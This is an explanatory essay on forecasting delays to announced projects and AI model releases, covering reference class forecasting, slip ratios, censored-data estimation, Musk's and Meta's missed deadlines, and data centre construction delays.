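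Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, reject Flyvbjerg's inference because honest errors don't have to average out among selected projects. They took 461 proposed Swedish transport investments, treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones, and added random errors to create unbiased forecasts. Then they selected the 100 projects that looked best. When the errors had a standard deviation of 0.3, the selected projects cost about 15% more than forecast on average, although nobody had lied or been optimistic. These figures are for cost, but selection can bias time forecasts in the same way.

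Suppose a laboratory has five teams that could each build the promised model in eight months. Each team is equally likely to estimate six, eight or ten months, so the estimates are right on average. If the laboratory chooses the team with the shortest estimate, it announces six months 87% of the time and is then two months late.

The review team can correct the date without knowing which explanation is right, provided that the new project has the same causes of delay as the old ones. If the team also wants the laboratory to announce better dates, it needs to know which explanation is right. Reminding planners of past delays may make them less likely to overlook those delays, but it won't stop a company that benefits from announcing an early date.

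### Reference class forecasting

Kahneman once worked with a team on a new school curriculum in Israel. As Flyvbjerg retells the story, the members estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Someone asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years, and thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

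The expert's second answer is an example of *reference class forecasting*, which takes its starting estimate from a *reference class*, a set of sufficiently similar past cases. Flyvbjerg describes three steps.

1. Choose a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Find the distribution of their outcomes.
3. Decide where the new project belongs in that distribution.

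*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes finding good projects with valid data as the hardest and most time-consuming part of building a reference class, and says the class should include unsuccessful projects as well as successful ones.

Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016), in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects*, collected the original estimates and final results of 25 road projects. For each project they calculated the overrun, which is the actual figure minus the estimate, divided by the estimate. They sorted the overruns and found how much extra time or money would have been enough in 50% and in 80% of projects.

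| Stage of the project | Extra time, enough in 50% of cases | Extra time, enough in 80% | Extra cost, enough in 50% | Extra cost, enough in 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted in principle | 26% | 75% | 13% | 44% |
| Resources set aside | 22% | 53% | 7% | 34% |
| Funded and ready for bids | 8% | 26% | −1% | 14% |

A schedule overrun of 26% is a slip ratio of 1.26. If the first row applied to the laboratory's announcement, the median date would be month 7.6 and the 80th percentile would be month 10.5.

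Schedules need larger corrections than budgets at every stage. Just before construction, the typical budget was about right, but nine out of ten projects still finished late. Cost overruns are therefore a poor guide to delays. In a comparison sample of 863 road projects from 34 countries, costs overran by 20% on average and schedules by 38%.

### The tail of IT projects

Software projects are probably more like AI work than road projects are. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) uses cost data from 4,677 IT projects. The median project cost what its managers had estimated, but the average ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.8 because a few projects far exceeded their estimates. One project with a budget of $1,500 cost $425,000.

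The large overruns followed a *power law*, which makes extreme outcomes far more common than they would be under a bell curve. If X is the ratio of the actual figure to the estimate, then for two values x and y in the tail,

P(X > y, given X > x) = (y/x)^−(α−1).

A smaller α means a heavier tail. The researchers estimated α at 2.3 for cost and 3.3 for schedules, though they had schedule data on only 962 projects. These values imply that 12% of projects that exceed twice their estimated cost also exceed ten times that estimate, while only about 2.5% of projects that exceed twice their estimated duration exceed it tenfold.

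Cost overruns can be much larger than schedule overruns, so someone who uses cost figures to forecast a date could expect far too much delay. Flyvbjerg and Budzier, in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, found that one in six IT projects was an extreme outlier, with an average cost overrun of 200% but a schedule overrun of almost 70%.

The data contain no cancelled projects, because organisations rarely record how those would have turned out. A forecaster who estimates the tail of the distribution from this sample has to add the chance of cancellation separately.

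### Objections to using past projects

The choice of reference class can determine the forecast. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* gives the example of an article that estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the 2016 US election at 3%. Its reference class was candidates who are good with the media but "could never be president", and none had ever won. To avoid this, a forecaster can use the simplest class available or average the results from several. The review team could look at the laboratory's own past releases, those of all AI companies, and software projects in general. The first class is the most similar but may have only four members. If the three classes give median dates of month 7, month 8 and month 12, the forecast depends heavily on the choice of class, and the team should widen its range.

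Another objection is that old projects may not resemble AI work. Flyvbjerg accepts that a suitable class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. Kahneman and Tversky's answer is to compare overruns instead of durations. The time it takes to build a road is no guide to how many months a model needs, but the two slip ratios may be similar if both depend on how realistically people plan. This argument is more convincing for finishing and releasing a model, which companies have done many times, than for a research breakthrough, because slip ratios cannot show that a missing discovery is possible.

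A known correction can also change people's behaviour. Managers who are given extra time may use it up, a version of Parkinson's law. The Hong Kong study found no strong evidence of this for money, since half of the projects spent less than their early budget estimate. A correction can also become outdated if planners start to pad their own estimates. Suppose the laboratory learns that the review team adds a third to every announced date, and starts announcing month 8 where it would have announced month 6. The team would then expect the release in month 10.7 instead of month 8. A British transport official said in 2012 that the allowance for optimism in cost estimates had become too high compared with actual results. The team should therefore keep updating its slip ratios, and leave its correction out of the schedule that the laboratory's engineers work to.

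### Ten past announcements

Suppose the review team finds ten earlier announcements of AI models. The laboratories have delivered seven, and three are overdue. The figures are invented, and the rows are sorted by slip ratio.

| Model | Months announced | Months taken | Slip ratio | Models still open just before this ratio | Estimated chance of delivery by this ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 10 | 10% |
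| B | 12 | 11 | 0.92 | 9 | 20% |
| C | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 8 | 30% |
| D | 6 | 7 | 1.17 | 7 | 40% |
| E | 3 | 4 | 1.33 | 6 | 50% |
| F | 6 | 9 so far | above 1.50 | | |
| G | 4 | 7 | 1.75 | 4 | 63% |
| H | 5 | 10 | 2.00 | 3 | 75% |
| I | 8 | 18 so far | above 2.25 | | |
| J | 4 | 10 so far | above 2.50 | | |

The easiest approach is to drop F, I and J, because nobody knows their final ratios. The seven delivered models have a median ratio of 1.17. Three (43%) arrived on time, and all seven arrived within twice the announced time. For a model announced for month 6, this approach implies that the median release is in month 7 and that release by month 12 is certain.

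These figures are too optimistic because models that take longer are more likely to be missing from the data. Treating the overdue models as if they arrived today is only slightly better. It raises the median to 1.42, but it also implies that every model arrives within 2.5 times the announced time.

The overdue models are right-censored. The *Kaplan-Meier estimate*, a standard method in medical statistics, uses their minimum slip ratios without guessing the final values. Let nᵢ be the number of models still open just before ratio rᵢ, and dᵢ the number delivered at that ratio. The chance that a model is still undelivered after ratio r is the product, over all delivery ratios up to r, of

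1 − dᵢ/nᵢ.

Up to ratio 1.33, no model has left the data except by delivery, so the estimate is a simple count. Five of the ten models are still open. Model F has been open for 1.5 times its announced period, and then the team loses sight of it. It counts among the open models at every ratio up to 1.5 but not afterwards, which leaves four. One of these four arrives at ratio 1.75 and one of the remaining three at ratio 2. The chance of still waiting at ratio 2 is therefore

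0.5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 25%.

So 75% of models arrive within twice the announced time, instead of 100%. The median model takes 1.33 times the announced time instead of 1.17, and the chance of arriving on time is 30% instead of 43%.

The method assumes that an overdue model has the same prospects as other models that were open at the same ratio. This assumption is wrong if the laboratory has quietly abandoned the model. If all three overdue models have been abandoned, the chance of delivery never rises above 70%. The team should look for signs of cancellation and count a cancelled model as never delivered.

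The team should also build its list from announcements, because a list of releases leaves out every model that hasn't been released. If a laboratory changes its date, the slip ratio should still use the first date, because otherwise a laboratory could postpone a model five times and count as punctual by meeting its latest date.

Even a careful estimate from ten cases is rough. If three of ten deliveries were on time, the 95% confidence interval for the true on-time rate is about 7% to 65%.

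### From slip ratios to months

The first four rows of the next table come from the ten announcements. No model arrived after a ratio of 2, so the estimate stays at 75% beyond that point and we can't calculate the 90th percentile from these announcements.

The team can use the IT projects to estimate the missing part of the tail. With an α of 3.3, a project that has passed twice its planned duration has a (3/2)^−2.3, or 39%, chance of also passing three times. Multiplying this by the 25% of models still open at twice their planned duration gives about 10%, so the 90th percentile is about three times the planned duration.

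| Chance of release by then | Slip ratio | Month, if the laboratory announced month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.83 | 5 |
| 30% | 1.00 | 6 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 8 |
| 75% | 2.00 | 12 |
| 90% | 3.00 | 18 |

These are the dates and probabilities in the team's original forecast. Because the IT data exclude canceled projects, the 10% left for "later or never" is probably too low for a laboratory that often cancels models.

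The same ratios can correct other announcements. A model promised in 12 months would have a median release date of month 16 and a 90th percentile of month 36. This assumes that delays grow in proportion to the time announced, which may not hold for very short periods. A two-week safety review at the end could easily make a model promised in one week take three, a slip ratio of 3. With enough data, the team should check short and long promises separately.

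### Adding what the team knows about this project

Suppose an engineer tells the team that the laboratory has finished training the model and that the release will come in month 6 as planned. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way to combine such knowledge with the reference class, although they had not systematically tested it. The expert first makes an estimate from the details of the case. The forecaster then moves it towards the class average:

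corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (expert's estimate − class average).

Here ρ is the correlation between the expert's past predictions and the outcomes. If there are no records, the forecaster can estimate the share of the time, p, that the expert would correctly pick which of two projects will finish later, and use 2p − 1 as a crude substitute for ρ. This gives 0.6 for an expert who is right 80% of the time and zero for one who is guessing.

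The median is a better centre for slip ratios than the average because a few very long delays pull the average up. The review team's median is month 8 and the engineer's estimate is month 6. With ρ at 0.6, the corrected estimate is 8 + 0.6 × (6 − 8), or month 6.8.

The engineer's information moves the central date by more than a month but narrows the range of plausible dates by only 20%, much less than people expect. Under standard assumptions, it multiplies the width of the range by √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.8 here.

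If the team has enough data, it can instead compare the model with past models at the same stage, as the curriculum expert did. How much this helps depends on the type of project. In Hong Kong, the extra time needed to cover 80% of cases fell from 75% to 26% as projects approached construction. *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty* (Little, 2006) found almost no such improvement at the software company Landmark Graphics, where the range of the ratio between actual and estimated duration stayed nearly the same throughout a project. "Training is finished" therefore justifies a smaller correction only if past models at that stage have kept to their dates better than models at earlier stages.

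### After a first postponement

Suppose that at month 6 the laboratory postpones the release to month 9. If the team ignores the new date and updates its original forecast, the median is month 10.4 and the chance of release by month 9 is 38%. If it instead treats the postponement as a new three-month announcement and applies the same slip ratios, the median is month 10 and the chance of release by month 9 is 30%.

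The central dates almost agree, but long delays are more likely under the updated original forecast. It has a 14% chance of no release by month 18, while the fresh start has a 10% chance of no release by month 15. A fresh start leaves out the possibility that the first delay revealed something about the project.

Suppose, for example, that half of all projects are well run and have a 50% chance of meeting any given date, while the other half are in trouble and have a 10% chance. The overall chance of meeting the first date is 30%. If a project misses that date, the probability that it is in trouble rises from 50% to 64%, and its chance of meeting the second date is 24%. If it misses the second date too, its chance of meeting the third is 19%.

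Little found that later estimates at Landmark were about as uncertain as early ones, relative to the time remaining. This is a reason not to count on a laboratory's next date being more reliable after an embarrassing miss, although the laboratory may choose it more carefully and will know more about the remaining work. Landmark's data contain 882 estimates for 121 projects, or about seven per project. Shape of Code's *multiple estimates for the same project* (2021) describes them as the only public record of software rescheduling. They cover only completed projects, so they can't show how often a postponement is the first sign that a project will never finish.

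## What happened to announced AI milestones

The review team's ten past announcements are fictional, but journalists have collected a much larger set of real ones. In June 2026 The New York Times published an analysis of the goals Elon Musk has publicly set for his companies, including Tesla, SpaceX and xAI. According to NDTV, the journalists reviewed more than 69,000 social media posts and public comments from 15 years and found 602 business goals with deadlines. Musk met about 19% of them on time.

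### Musk's 602 goals

陈 (2026) gives the fullest summary of the method in *马斯克，十五年画了600多张“饼”，实现不到三分之一*. The journalists used posts from 2011 to January 2026 and 19 calls between Tesla and its investors since 2021. They counted a statement only if Musk publicly promised something by a future date, and they left out podcasts and press interviews. The numbers in the last column are calculated from the percentages.

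| Outcome | Share of goals | Number of goals |
|---|---|---|
| Met on time | 19% | 114 |
| Late, or never met | 35% | 211 |
| Impossible to check | 33% | 199 |
| Deadline still to come | 13% | 78 |

The 19% is a share of all 602 goals, including the 78 that aren't due yet. Of the goals already due, Musk met 22% on time, or 35% of those the journalists could check. If he met every uncheckable goal on time, his rate for all goals already due would be 60%.

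The true figure is probably much nearer 22% than 60%, because companies usually publicise successes and seldom announce failures. Musk did announce one in April 2026, when he conceded, as 陈 reports, that Teslas with an older computer can't run the self-driving software he had promised for them in 2023. Some of the other uncheckable goals were too vague to count as either met or missed.

A forecaster who hears a new date from Musk might therefore start with about a one in three chance, or somewhat less, that he will meet it. Similarly, 30% of Waterloo thesis students finished by the date they gave as their best estimate. The comparison is loose, since the researchers asked the students for accurate predictions and Musk was setting goals, but it suggests that his record is less unusual than its reputation implies.

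We can't calculate a slip ratio from these figures, because one category combines goals met a week late with goals never met. The analysis is a little more informative about SpaceX, which accounts for about 150 of the goals. The Daily Beast reports that SpaceX completed 32% of these within a year of the target date, while 19% were more than a year late or never happened. The remaining half could not be checked or had deadlines too far in the future. So SpaceX met about 63% of its goals with a known outcome within a year of the target date. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 35% for all companies, because both the test and the projects are different.

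Musk's success rate has fallen. In 2015 he set 13 goals and met nearly three quarters of them, and in 2020 he set 27 and met fewer than half on schedule. If those figures mean 9 of 13 and 13 of 27, he met more goals in 2020 despite the lower rate, and chance alone would produce a drop at least that large nearly one time in five. The full series is better evidence. FlowingData (2026) notes that the number of goals met per year has changed little over the past five years, while the rate of goals not met appears to be rising.

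The decline has several possible causes. Bug's *Elon Musk*, a Croatian summary, suggests that the projects became technically harder and more expensive. Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer and former friend of Musk, told The New York Times that Musk had become less careful about whether his remarks were true.

Part of the decline could also come from counting the same project repeatedly. Suppose a company finishes nine of its ten projects on time, while the tenth misses nine yearly deadlines. Counting goals would give nine successes and nine failures, or 50%, although 90% of the projects were on time. More than 60 of Musk's 602 goals concern self-driving cars and 19 concern Mars, so the list contains much less information than 602 separate projects would.

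For the same reason, and because they all come from one person, the data are a weak guide to how accurate other executives' dates are. Jon McNeill, a former president of Tesla, said that Musk always sets extremely challenging goals because he thinks small steps can't produce a breakthrough. Dates set this way are targets, and a laboratory that announces its engineers' estimate may be considerably more accurate.

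### What Tesla did on time

At a Tesla event in 2019, Musk said of his own record, "Sometimes I'm not on time. But I get it done" (CNN, 2019).

Hudson Labs (2026) lists 47 predictions that Musk made about Tesla between February 2019 and January 2022, and gives the dates of many outcomes. By July 2026, 8 had come true by their deadline, 36 had not, 1 was impossible to settle and 2 weren't due yet. Of the settled predictions, 18% came true on time, compared with 35% in the larger analysis, but the list also includes prices, sales figures and remarks in interviews. Its scoring is also strict. Musk said that Tesla would comfortably exceed 500,000 deliveries in 2020, and the 499,550 it delivered count as a miss.

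Tesla eventually delivered many of the late items. The European factory took 1.1 times as long as Musk had announced, the Model S Plaid 1.5 times and the Cybertruck 1.9 times. Tesla's insurance product took 4.2 times as long, though that meant four months instead of one. The $25,000 fully autonomous car had not arrived nearly three years after its deadline.

None of Musk's eight successful predictions required a car to drive itself, and all ten predictions that did require it failed. Among the successes, Musk announced the sites of two factories before the dates he had given. Tesla released a limited test version of its driving software on the day he had named, and showed a walking prototype of its humanoid robot within the promised year. The other four were the start of production in Shanghai, a return to profit, a year of fast sales growth, and production of the Model Y, which began almost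 eight months before the deadline.

### AI models and products

Judging whether AI releases were on time requires separating public promises from internal targets reported in the press. A company that sets an internal target hasn't promised outsiders anything, and journalists have more reason to report a target that was missed. Reported internal targets therefore make companies look less punctual than they are.

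The table contains both kinds. If a promise names only a month or a year, the slip ratio uses the last day of that period, which favours the company. The Tesla dates come from Hudson Labs. The two Grok dates come from Musk's July 2024 posts on X about xAI's language models.

| Product | Promise | Kind | Outcome | Reported cause of delay | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla driving software, limited beta | October 2020: on 20 October | Public | 20 October 2020 | – | 1.0 |
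| Tesla robot prototype | August 2021: probably in 2022 | Public | 30 September 2022 | – | 0.8 |
| Tesla driving software, subscription | April 2020: by the end of 2020 | Public | 17 July 2021 | – | 1.8 |
| Tesla robotaxis in some markets | April 2020: in 2021, if regulators agree | Public | Small paid pilot on 22 June 2025 | Cars still needed supervision | 3.1 |
| xAI's Grok 2 | July 2024: in August | Public | 13 August 2024, as a beta | – | 0.7 |
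| xAI's Grok 3 | July 2024: end of the year | Public | 17 February 2025, as a beta | – | 1.3 |
| Meta's Behemoth | June 2025, later "fall or later" | Internal | Abandoned | Too little improvement | None |
| Meta's Avocado | January 2026: mid-March | Internal | 8 April 2026, as Muse Spark | Weak test results | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Developer access to Muse Spark | With the model, in April 2026 | Internal | 9 July 2026, US preview | Bugs, missing infrastructure | Unknown |
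| The same | 3 June 2026: "this month" | Public | 9 July 2026, US preview | – | 1.3 |

Three of the seven public promises in the table were met on time. This fraction is not an estimate of how often AI companies meet their deadlines, because the table deliberately includes successes and six of the seven promises came from Musk.

Behemoth was to be the largest of Meta's Llama 4 models. Nusca (2025), in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the release had slipped first to June 2025 and then to "fall or later" because engineers were struggling to improve the model substantially. Meta had never publicly committed to a date. By July, Meta had finished training the model but was holding it back because of poor internal results, according to Slashdot's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model*. In August, Slashdot's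 *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again* (2025) relayed a report that a new team had abandoned Behemoth and was starting from scratch.

A forecaster who applied an ordinary slip ratio to the June date would have expected Behemoth in late summer or autumn. The outcome falls in the "later or never" row of the review team's forecast.

The new team's model, code-named Avocado, finished the first and longest stage of training at the end of 2025, and in January the team set a release target of mid-March. In March The New York Times reported that Meta had put off the release to at least May. In internal tests Avocado had beaten Google's Gemini 2.5, then a year old, but not Gemini 3.0, which Google had released in November. A company that waits until its model compares well with its rivals' models has to meet a standard that rises as those rivals improve, and this can lengthen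 a delay even when the work goes to plan.

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026). That was about three and a half weeks after the internal target of mid-March and at least three weeks before May, the earliest date given in a March press report. The report may have been accurate when it appeared, but anyone who adopted its date had a worse forecast than someone who expected a modest slip from the internal target.

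Even Avocado's release date depends on what the code name meant. Axios treats Avocado as the model that became Muse Spark. Reuters' *Meta unveils first AI model from costly superintelligence team* (2026) calls it the internal name for a family of models, and Quartz (2026) applies it to the upgraded version 1.1, which Meta released on 9 July. By Quartz's usage, Avocado was almost four months late. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether a company met an internal target if they don't know which product the target was for.

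Meta launched its new AI model in April but repeatedly delayed developer access. Because the model isn't downloadable, other companies need an application programming interface (API) to build it into their own software. Mint's *Meta keeps delaying the release of its new AI model to developers*, another Wall Street Journal report, says that Meta first planned to release the API around the time of the launch. Two days after the launch, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it would be "coming soon". Bugs and a need for more infrastructure delayed it to May, and Meta later postponed it to June. On 2 June it had no planned release date. The next day, a spokesperson told reporters that Meta was looking forward to releasing it that month, according to Reuters' *Meta repeatedly pushes back new AI model release for developers, WSJ says*.

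Meta's post, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, is dated 9 July, nine days after the end of June. Meta took 36 days from the spokesperson's statement, having allowed itself at most 27, which gives a slip ratio of 1.3. The API was three months late relative to the original plan, but a forecaster who saw only the second promise would think the project had been nearly on time.

### Why companies give early dates, or none

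Musk's companies depend on investors who pay for things that don't exist yet. 陈 reports that SpaceX valued itself at $1.25 trillion before its shares went on sale in June 2026, and that much of this valuation depended on whether Musk could deliver plans such as data centres in orbit. A lawyer who has reviewed Tesla's filings said that the market trades on what Musk says. A near date makes future revenue look more valuable, and even if the date slips, the company has benefited in the meantime.

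Punishment for a missed date is less certain. Musk and Tesla paid $40 million in 2018 to settle a fraud case, but it was about his claim that he already had the money to take Tesla private. Regulators can check whether money exists on a given day, but they would find it much harder to prove that someone who promised robotaxis for 2020 never expected to have them by then.

A date can also affect staff. Managers set ambitious targets to make people work faster, and a company that appears to be ahead finds it easier to hire. Meta had particular reason to care about this because it had invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI and made Scale's chief executive, Wang, responsible for catching up.

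Economists have studied *vaporware*, products that companies announce long before they are available and sometimes never deliver. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) uses a mathematical model to show that an early announcement can decide which technology wins if technologies become more useful as more people adopt them. The announcement leads some customers to wait for the new product instead of joining the rival's users. *Truth or Consequences* (Bayus, Jain and Rao, 2001) compares a model of strategic announcements with data on software products and concludes that some firms used vaporware deliberately to discourage competitors.

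This reasoning applies to AI only in part. A developer who has built a product around one company's API may not want to rebuild it, so a rival has an incentive to persuade developers to wait for its model. Wang's "coming soon" is consistent with that incentive, but equally consistent with him believing it. But switching between language models is often easy, so a developer who needs one today can use a competitor's and change later. Early dates should therefore deter rivals less than they did when customers bought software on disks and kept it for years.

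An announcement also has drawbacks, which explains why companies often give no date. Customers may stop buying the current product. The usual example is Osborne, a computer maker whose sales collapsed in 1983 after it discussed its next machine, though people still disagree about how much this contributed to its bankruptcy. Rivals can time their own releases around the announcement. Missed dates also become news stories, and companies can avoid this by giving no date and denying that anything is late.

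Eliashberg and Robertson (1988), in *New Product Preannouncing Behavior*, surveyed managers and found that smaller firms and those with less market power, which have fewer sales of their own to lose, were more likely to announce early. Meta mostly announced products without dates, although by that logic it should have been eager to announce dates because it was behind in AI models. In January 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, lowered expectations for the first models by telling investors that they would be good but that the "rapid trajectory" mattered more. In July, Zuckerberg and Wang acknowledged the next model, Watermelon, without saying when it would come. The failure of Behemoth may have made Meta cautious.

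A product announced without a date may still be on track and close to release. In July, Wang also gave no date for a version of Muse Spark with downloadable weights, and Meta later offered one to developers as Muse Spark Open. A record that includes only dated promises will miss deliveries like this one.

### Reading an announcement

To judge whether a newly announced milestone is likely to be delayed more or less than usual, a forecaster can ask who controls the outcome, how exact the wording is, which stage is verifiably complete, and whether the company can scale back the product to meet the date.

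Controlling an event seems to help a company meet its announced date when no technical problem remains. Tesla could choose a factory site whenever it liked, and it made both choices on time. But it also controlled the date of its Battery Day, an event for investors, and missed three successive dates for it. Two site choices and one event are too few to show whether control helps. The ten failed self-driving predictions suggest that a company can't control a discovery by announcing it, but they count as little more than one case because the same missing capability made all of them fail.

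A condition such as "if regulators agree" seems to put the date in someone else's control, and it offers a ready explanation if the date passes. When Tesla's robotaxis failed to appear in 2020, Hudson Labs notes, the cars still needed human supervision, so regulatory approval was not the only thing missing.

Exact wording makes a promise easier to check, whether or not it makes delivery more punctual. What Wang described as "coming soon" arrived 90 days later, and "soon" is too vague to tell whether that was late. When Apple postponed its revised Siri assistant in March 2025, it expected to deliver the features "in the coming year", which could mean by March 2026 or at any time before the end of 2026. OpenAI did not define its research-intern goal until the day it declared the goal met.

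The most exact promise in the table was Musk's that Tesla would release its beta on 20 October, and Tesla released it that day. But he made the promise only eight days in advance, when the software was presumably almost ready. People tend to name a day only when it is close, so the table can't separate the effect of an exact date from that of a short wait. Meta's promise of "this month" was also fairly exact and short-term, and Meta missed it.

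News that a model has finished a training stage is less informative than it sounds. Behemoth and Avocado both finished their first training stage, but Meta released one about three months later and abandoned the other. The engineer's statement to the review team that training was finished would have been true of either model. The team should ask how the model performs in tests, and against which competitor. Outside partners were already testing the Muse Spark API when the spokesperson promised it for June. Their access was evidence that a working version existed, and the public release followed within weeks of the promise, though not by the end of June.

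A company can often meet a date by delivering less, but the table's public rows don't show that limiting a product gets it out on time. All three products that arrived on time were betas or prototypes, but three of the four late ones were also limited: Grok 3 was a beta, the robotaxi pilot began with about ten cars and a safety monitor in the front seat, and CNA's *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.1 with preview open to developers* describes a public preview for developers in the United States only. Since six of the seven products were limited, three picked at random would all be limited 57% of the time.

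The date depends on how much of the product has to be available. Meta's July preview doesn't meet the review team's condition if the team needs access from Europe, but the private tests in April were enough if it only needs evidence that outsiders can use the model. The team should therefore write down before the release which reduced versions would still count, and use a later distribution of dates for the full product than for a preview.

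## Prerequisites, bottlenecks and deliberate delays

So far the review team has treated the release as one wait with one slip ratio. Before the release, the laboratory has to train the model, test it and find enough computers to run it, and someone may also decide to hold the model back. If the team knows something about each of these steps, it can forecast them separately and combine the results.

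### The last prerequisite sets the date

An event that needs several things happens when the last of them is ready. With three prerequisites, its event time is

T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃).

If the prerequisites are independent, the chance that all of them are ready by month t is the product of their separate chances, F₁(t) × F₂(t) × F₃(t). If three prerequisites each have an 80% chance of being on time, the chance that all three are on time is 0.8³, or 51%. With five prerequisites it is 33%, and with ten it is 11%. For three prerequisites to have an 80% chance of all being on time, each needs a chance of about 93%.

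Assuming that prerequisites are independent is often a mistake, because one shortage or budget cut can delay every part of a project. Suppose a shared problem makes all three prerequisites late in 10% of cases. In the other 90%, each has an independent 89% chance of being on time, which keeps its overall chance at about 80%. The chance that all three are on time is then 0.9 × 0.89³, or 63%. With the same 80% chance for each prerequisite, that figure could be as high as 80%, if they are always late together, or as low as 40%, if no two are ever late at once.

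A shared problem also makes each delay more informative. In this example, if one prerequisite is late, the chance that each of the others is late rises from 20% to 56%. A team that learns that a data centre is late should find out why before it trusts the rest of the plan.

Planners often add up the median durations of the steps, which gives a date that is too early. Suppose each of three steps is equally likely to take two, three or seven months. The medians add up to nine months, but a single seven-month step pushes the total to at least eleven, so the chance of finishing within nine months is only 30%. The median total is 12 months. If the steps are done side by side, the chance that all three finish within their median of three months is also 30%. Adding up the worst cases is too pessimistic, because all three steps take seven months only once in 27 times. For steps done one after another,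 a planner can add the averages (4 + 4 + 4 = 12), which gives the average total but not necessarily the median.

Engineers use the *critical path method* for larger plans. They list the tasks, note what each one must wait for, and find the longest chain from start to finish. A delay on this chain delays the whole project. Other tasks have *slack*, which is how long they can slip without delaying the project. The figures in this small plan are invented.

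| Task | Waits for | Planned duration | If it goes badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the data centre | – | 4 months | 8 months (40% chance) |
| Prepare the training data | – | 3 months | 6 months (50% chance) |
| Train the model | Both of the above | 3 months | 5 months (30% chance) |
| Test the model | Training | 1 month | 1 month |

The longest planned chain takes eight months and runs through the data centre, training and testing. The training data have one month of slack. If the tasks are independent, the chance of finishing is only 21% by month 8, 51% by month 10 and 88% by month 12. In 30% of cases, training has to wait for the data, a delay that someone watching only the planned critical path would miss because preparing the data isn't on it.

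With fifty tasks there are too many combinations to list, so planners use simulation. A computer draws a duration for every task, works out the finishing date, and repeats this thousands of times. The forecast chance of finishing by a given month is the share of runs that do, though this can't account for tasks that planners failed to list. To include a shared cause of delay, such as a shortage, the program first draws whether it occurs and, if so, draws longer durations for all the tasks it affects. If the data centre in the example is late only when the training data are late too, the chance of finishing in eight months rises from 21% to 35%.

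### Data centres due in 2026

AI companies need data centres to train and run their models, and many of those due in the United States in 2026 are behind schedule. The research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30–50% of them would be late or never built (Sims, 2026, *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*). Sightline's list of 140 projects had at least 16 gigawatts of capacity due by the end of 2026, but only about 5 gigawatts was under construction, and a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. In 2025, developers delayed 26% of the capacity they had announced and moved the opening date of another 10%.

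Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, attributes nearly the same figures to another firm, Currence, which tracks 777 announced sites. The two outlooks probably share data, so they aren't independent confirmation. They differ on how much capacity developers had announced without visibly starting work: Sims gives another 16 GW, while Patrizio's figure of about 11 GW fits within the 16 GW total.

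The construction figures suggest more delay than the headline estimate of 30–50%. If 11 of 16 GW had no visible construction and building takes at least a year, about 69% of the capacity should miss 2026. The lower estimate makes sense only if many sites were further along than they looked or builders can work unusually fast. The figures may also describe the start of the year, even though Patrizio's article appeared in late July, because 5 GW and 11 GW add up to the whole 16 GW and leave nothing for sites that had opened since January.

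The Financial Times used a more direct method, summarised by the Greek site Infocom. SynMax tracked work at each site in satellite images, and the analysis checked the findings against permit documents from the data firm IIR Energy. Almost 40% of the projects due in 2026 looked likely to be significantly late, often by more than three months. The images showed that some sites were still at the digging stage, despite what company managers had said. However, a building that looks finished in the images may still lack power.

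For 2027, the two methods roughly agree. Sightline counted more than 25 GW due that year and less than 10 GW under construction, so over 60% had not been started. SynMax found no foundation work at 60% of the projects. Sightline measures capacity and SynMax counts projects, so the close match may be partly coincidence.

Neither method separates delay from cancellation well. Suppose 40% of the 16 GW, or 6.4 GW, is missing on 1 January 2027. All of it might open by the summer, or developers might abandon a quarter of it (1.6 GW), and the two situations look the same on 1 January. A forecaster should treat each unfinished site as right-censored until its owner cancels it or gives up the land or the power contract.

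The final share for 2026 won't be known until the year ends, but 40% or more seems a better guess than 30%. The satellite estimate is in the middle of Sightline's range, and the construction figures suggest a higher share.

The delays have shared causes. Builders told the Financial Times that they couldn't find enough electricians and pipe fitters, and the power grid can't supply every site. Sims also cites shortages of transformers and batteries. The effect on an AI company depends on whether it needs all its sites or only one. Suppose it has three, each with a 60% chance of being on time. The table compares independent delays with a shared shortage that makes all three late in 30% of cases. In the other 70%, each site independently has an 86% chance of being on time.

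| What the company needs | Independent delays | Shared shortage |
|---|---|---|
| All three sites on time | 22% | 44% |
| At least one site on time | 94% | 70% |

Owning several sites is therefore weaker insurance than it looks if they all depend on the same electricians.

### Why a late start need not mean a late finish

In the small plan above, suppose the training data are certain to take six months instead of three. The average finishing date moves by only 1.2 months, because in 40% of cases the data centre would have held up training until month 8 anyway. A delay can also cause a longer delay in later steps. A laboratory that is two weeks late for its slot on a rented cluster might have to wait two months for the next one.

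In 2023 some researchers made a similar point about an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports that most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big run, so the pause would not delay them. Chips would also keep improving, so companies could catch up quickly on better hardware once the pause ended.

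On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei wanted better security and alignment (making the model behave as people intend) and said that no particular incident prompted the decision. He will extend the delay if the company isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January.

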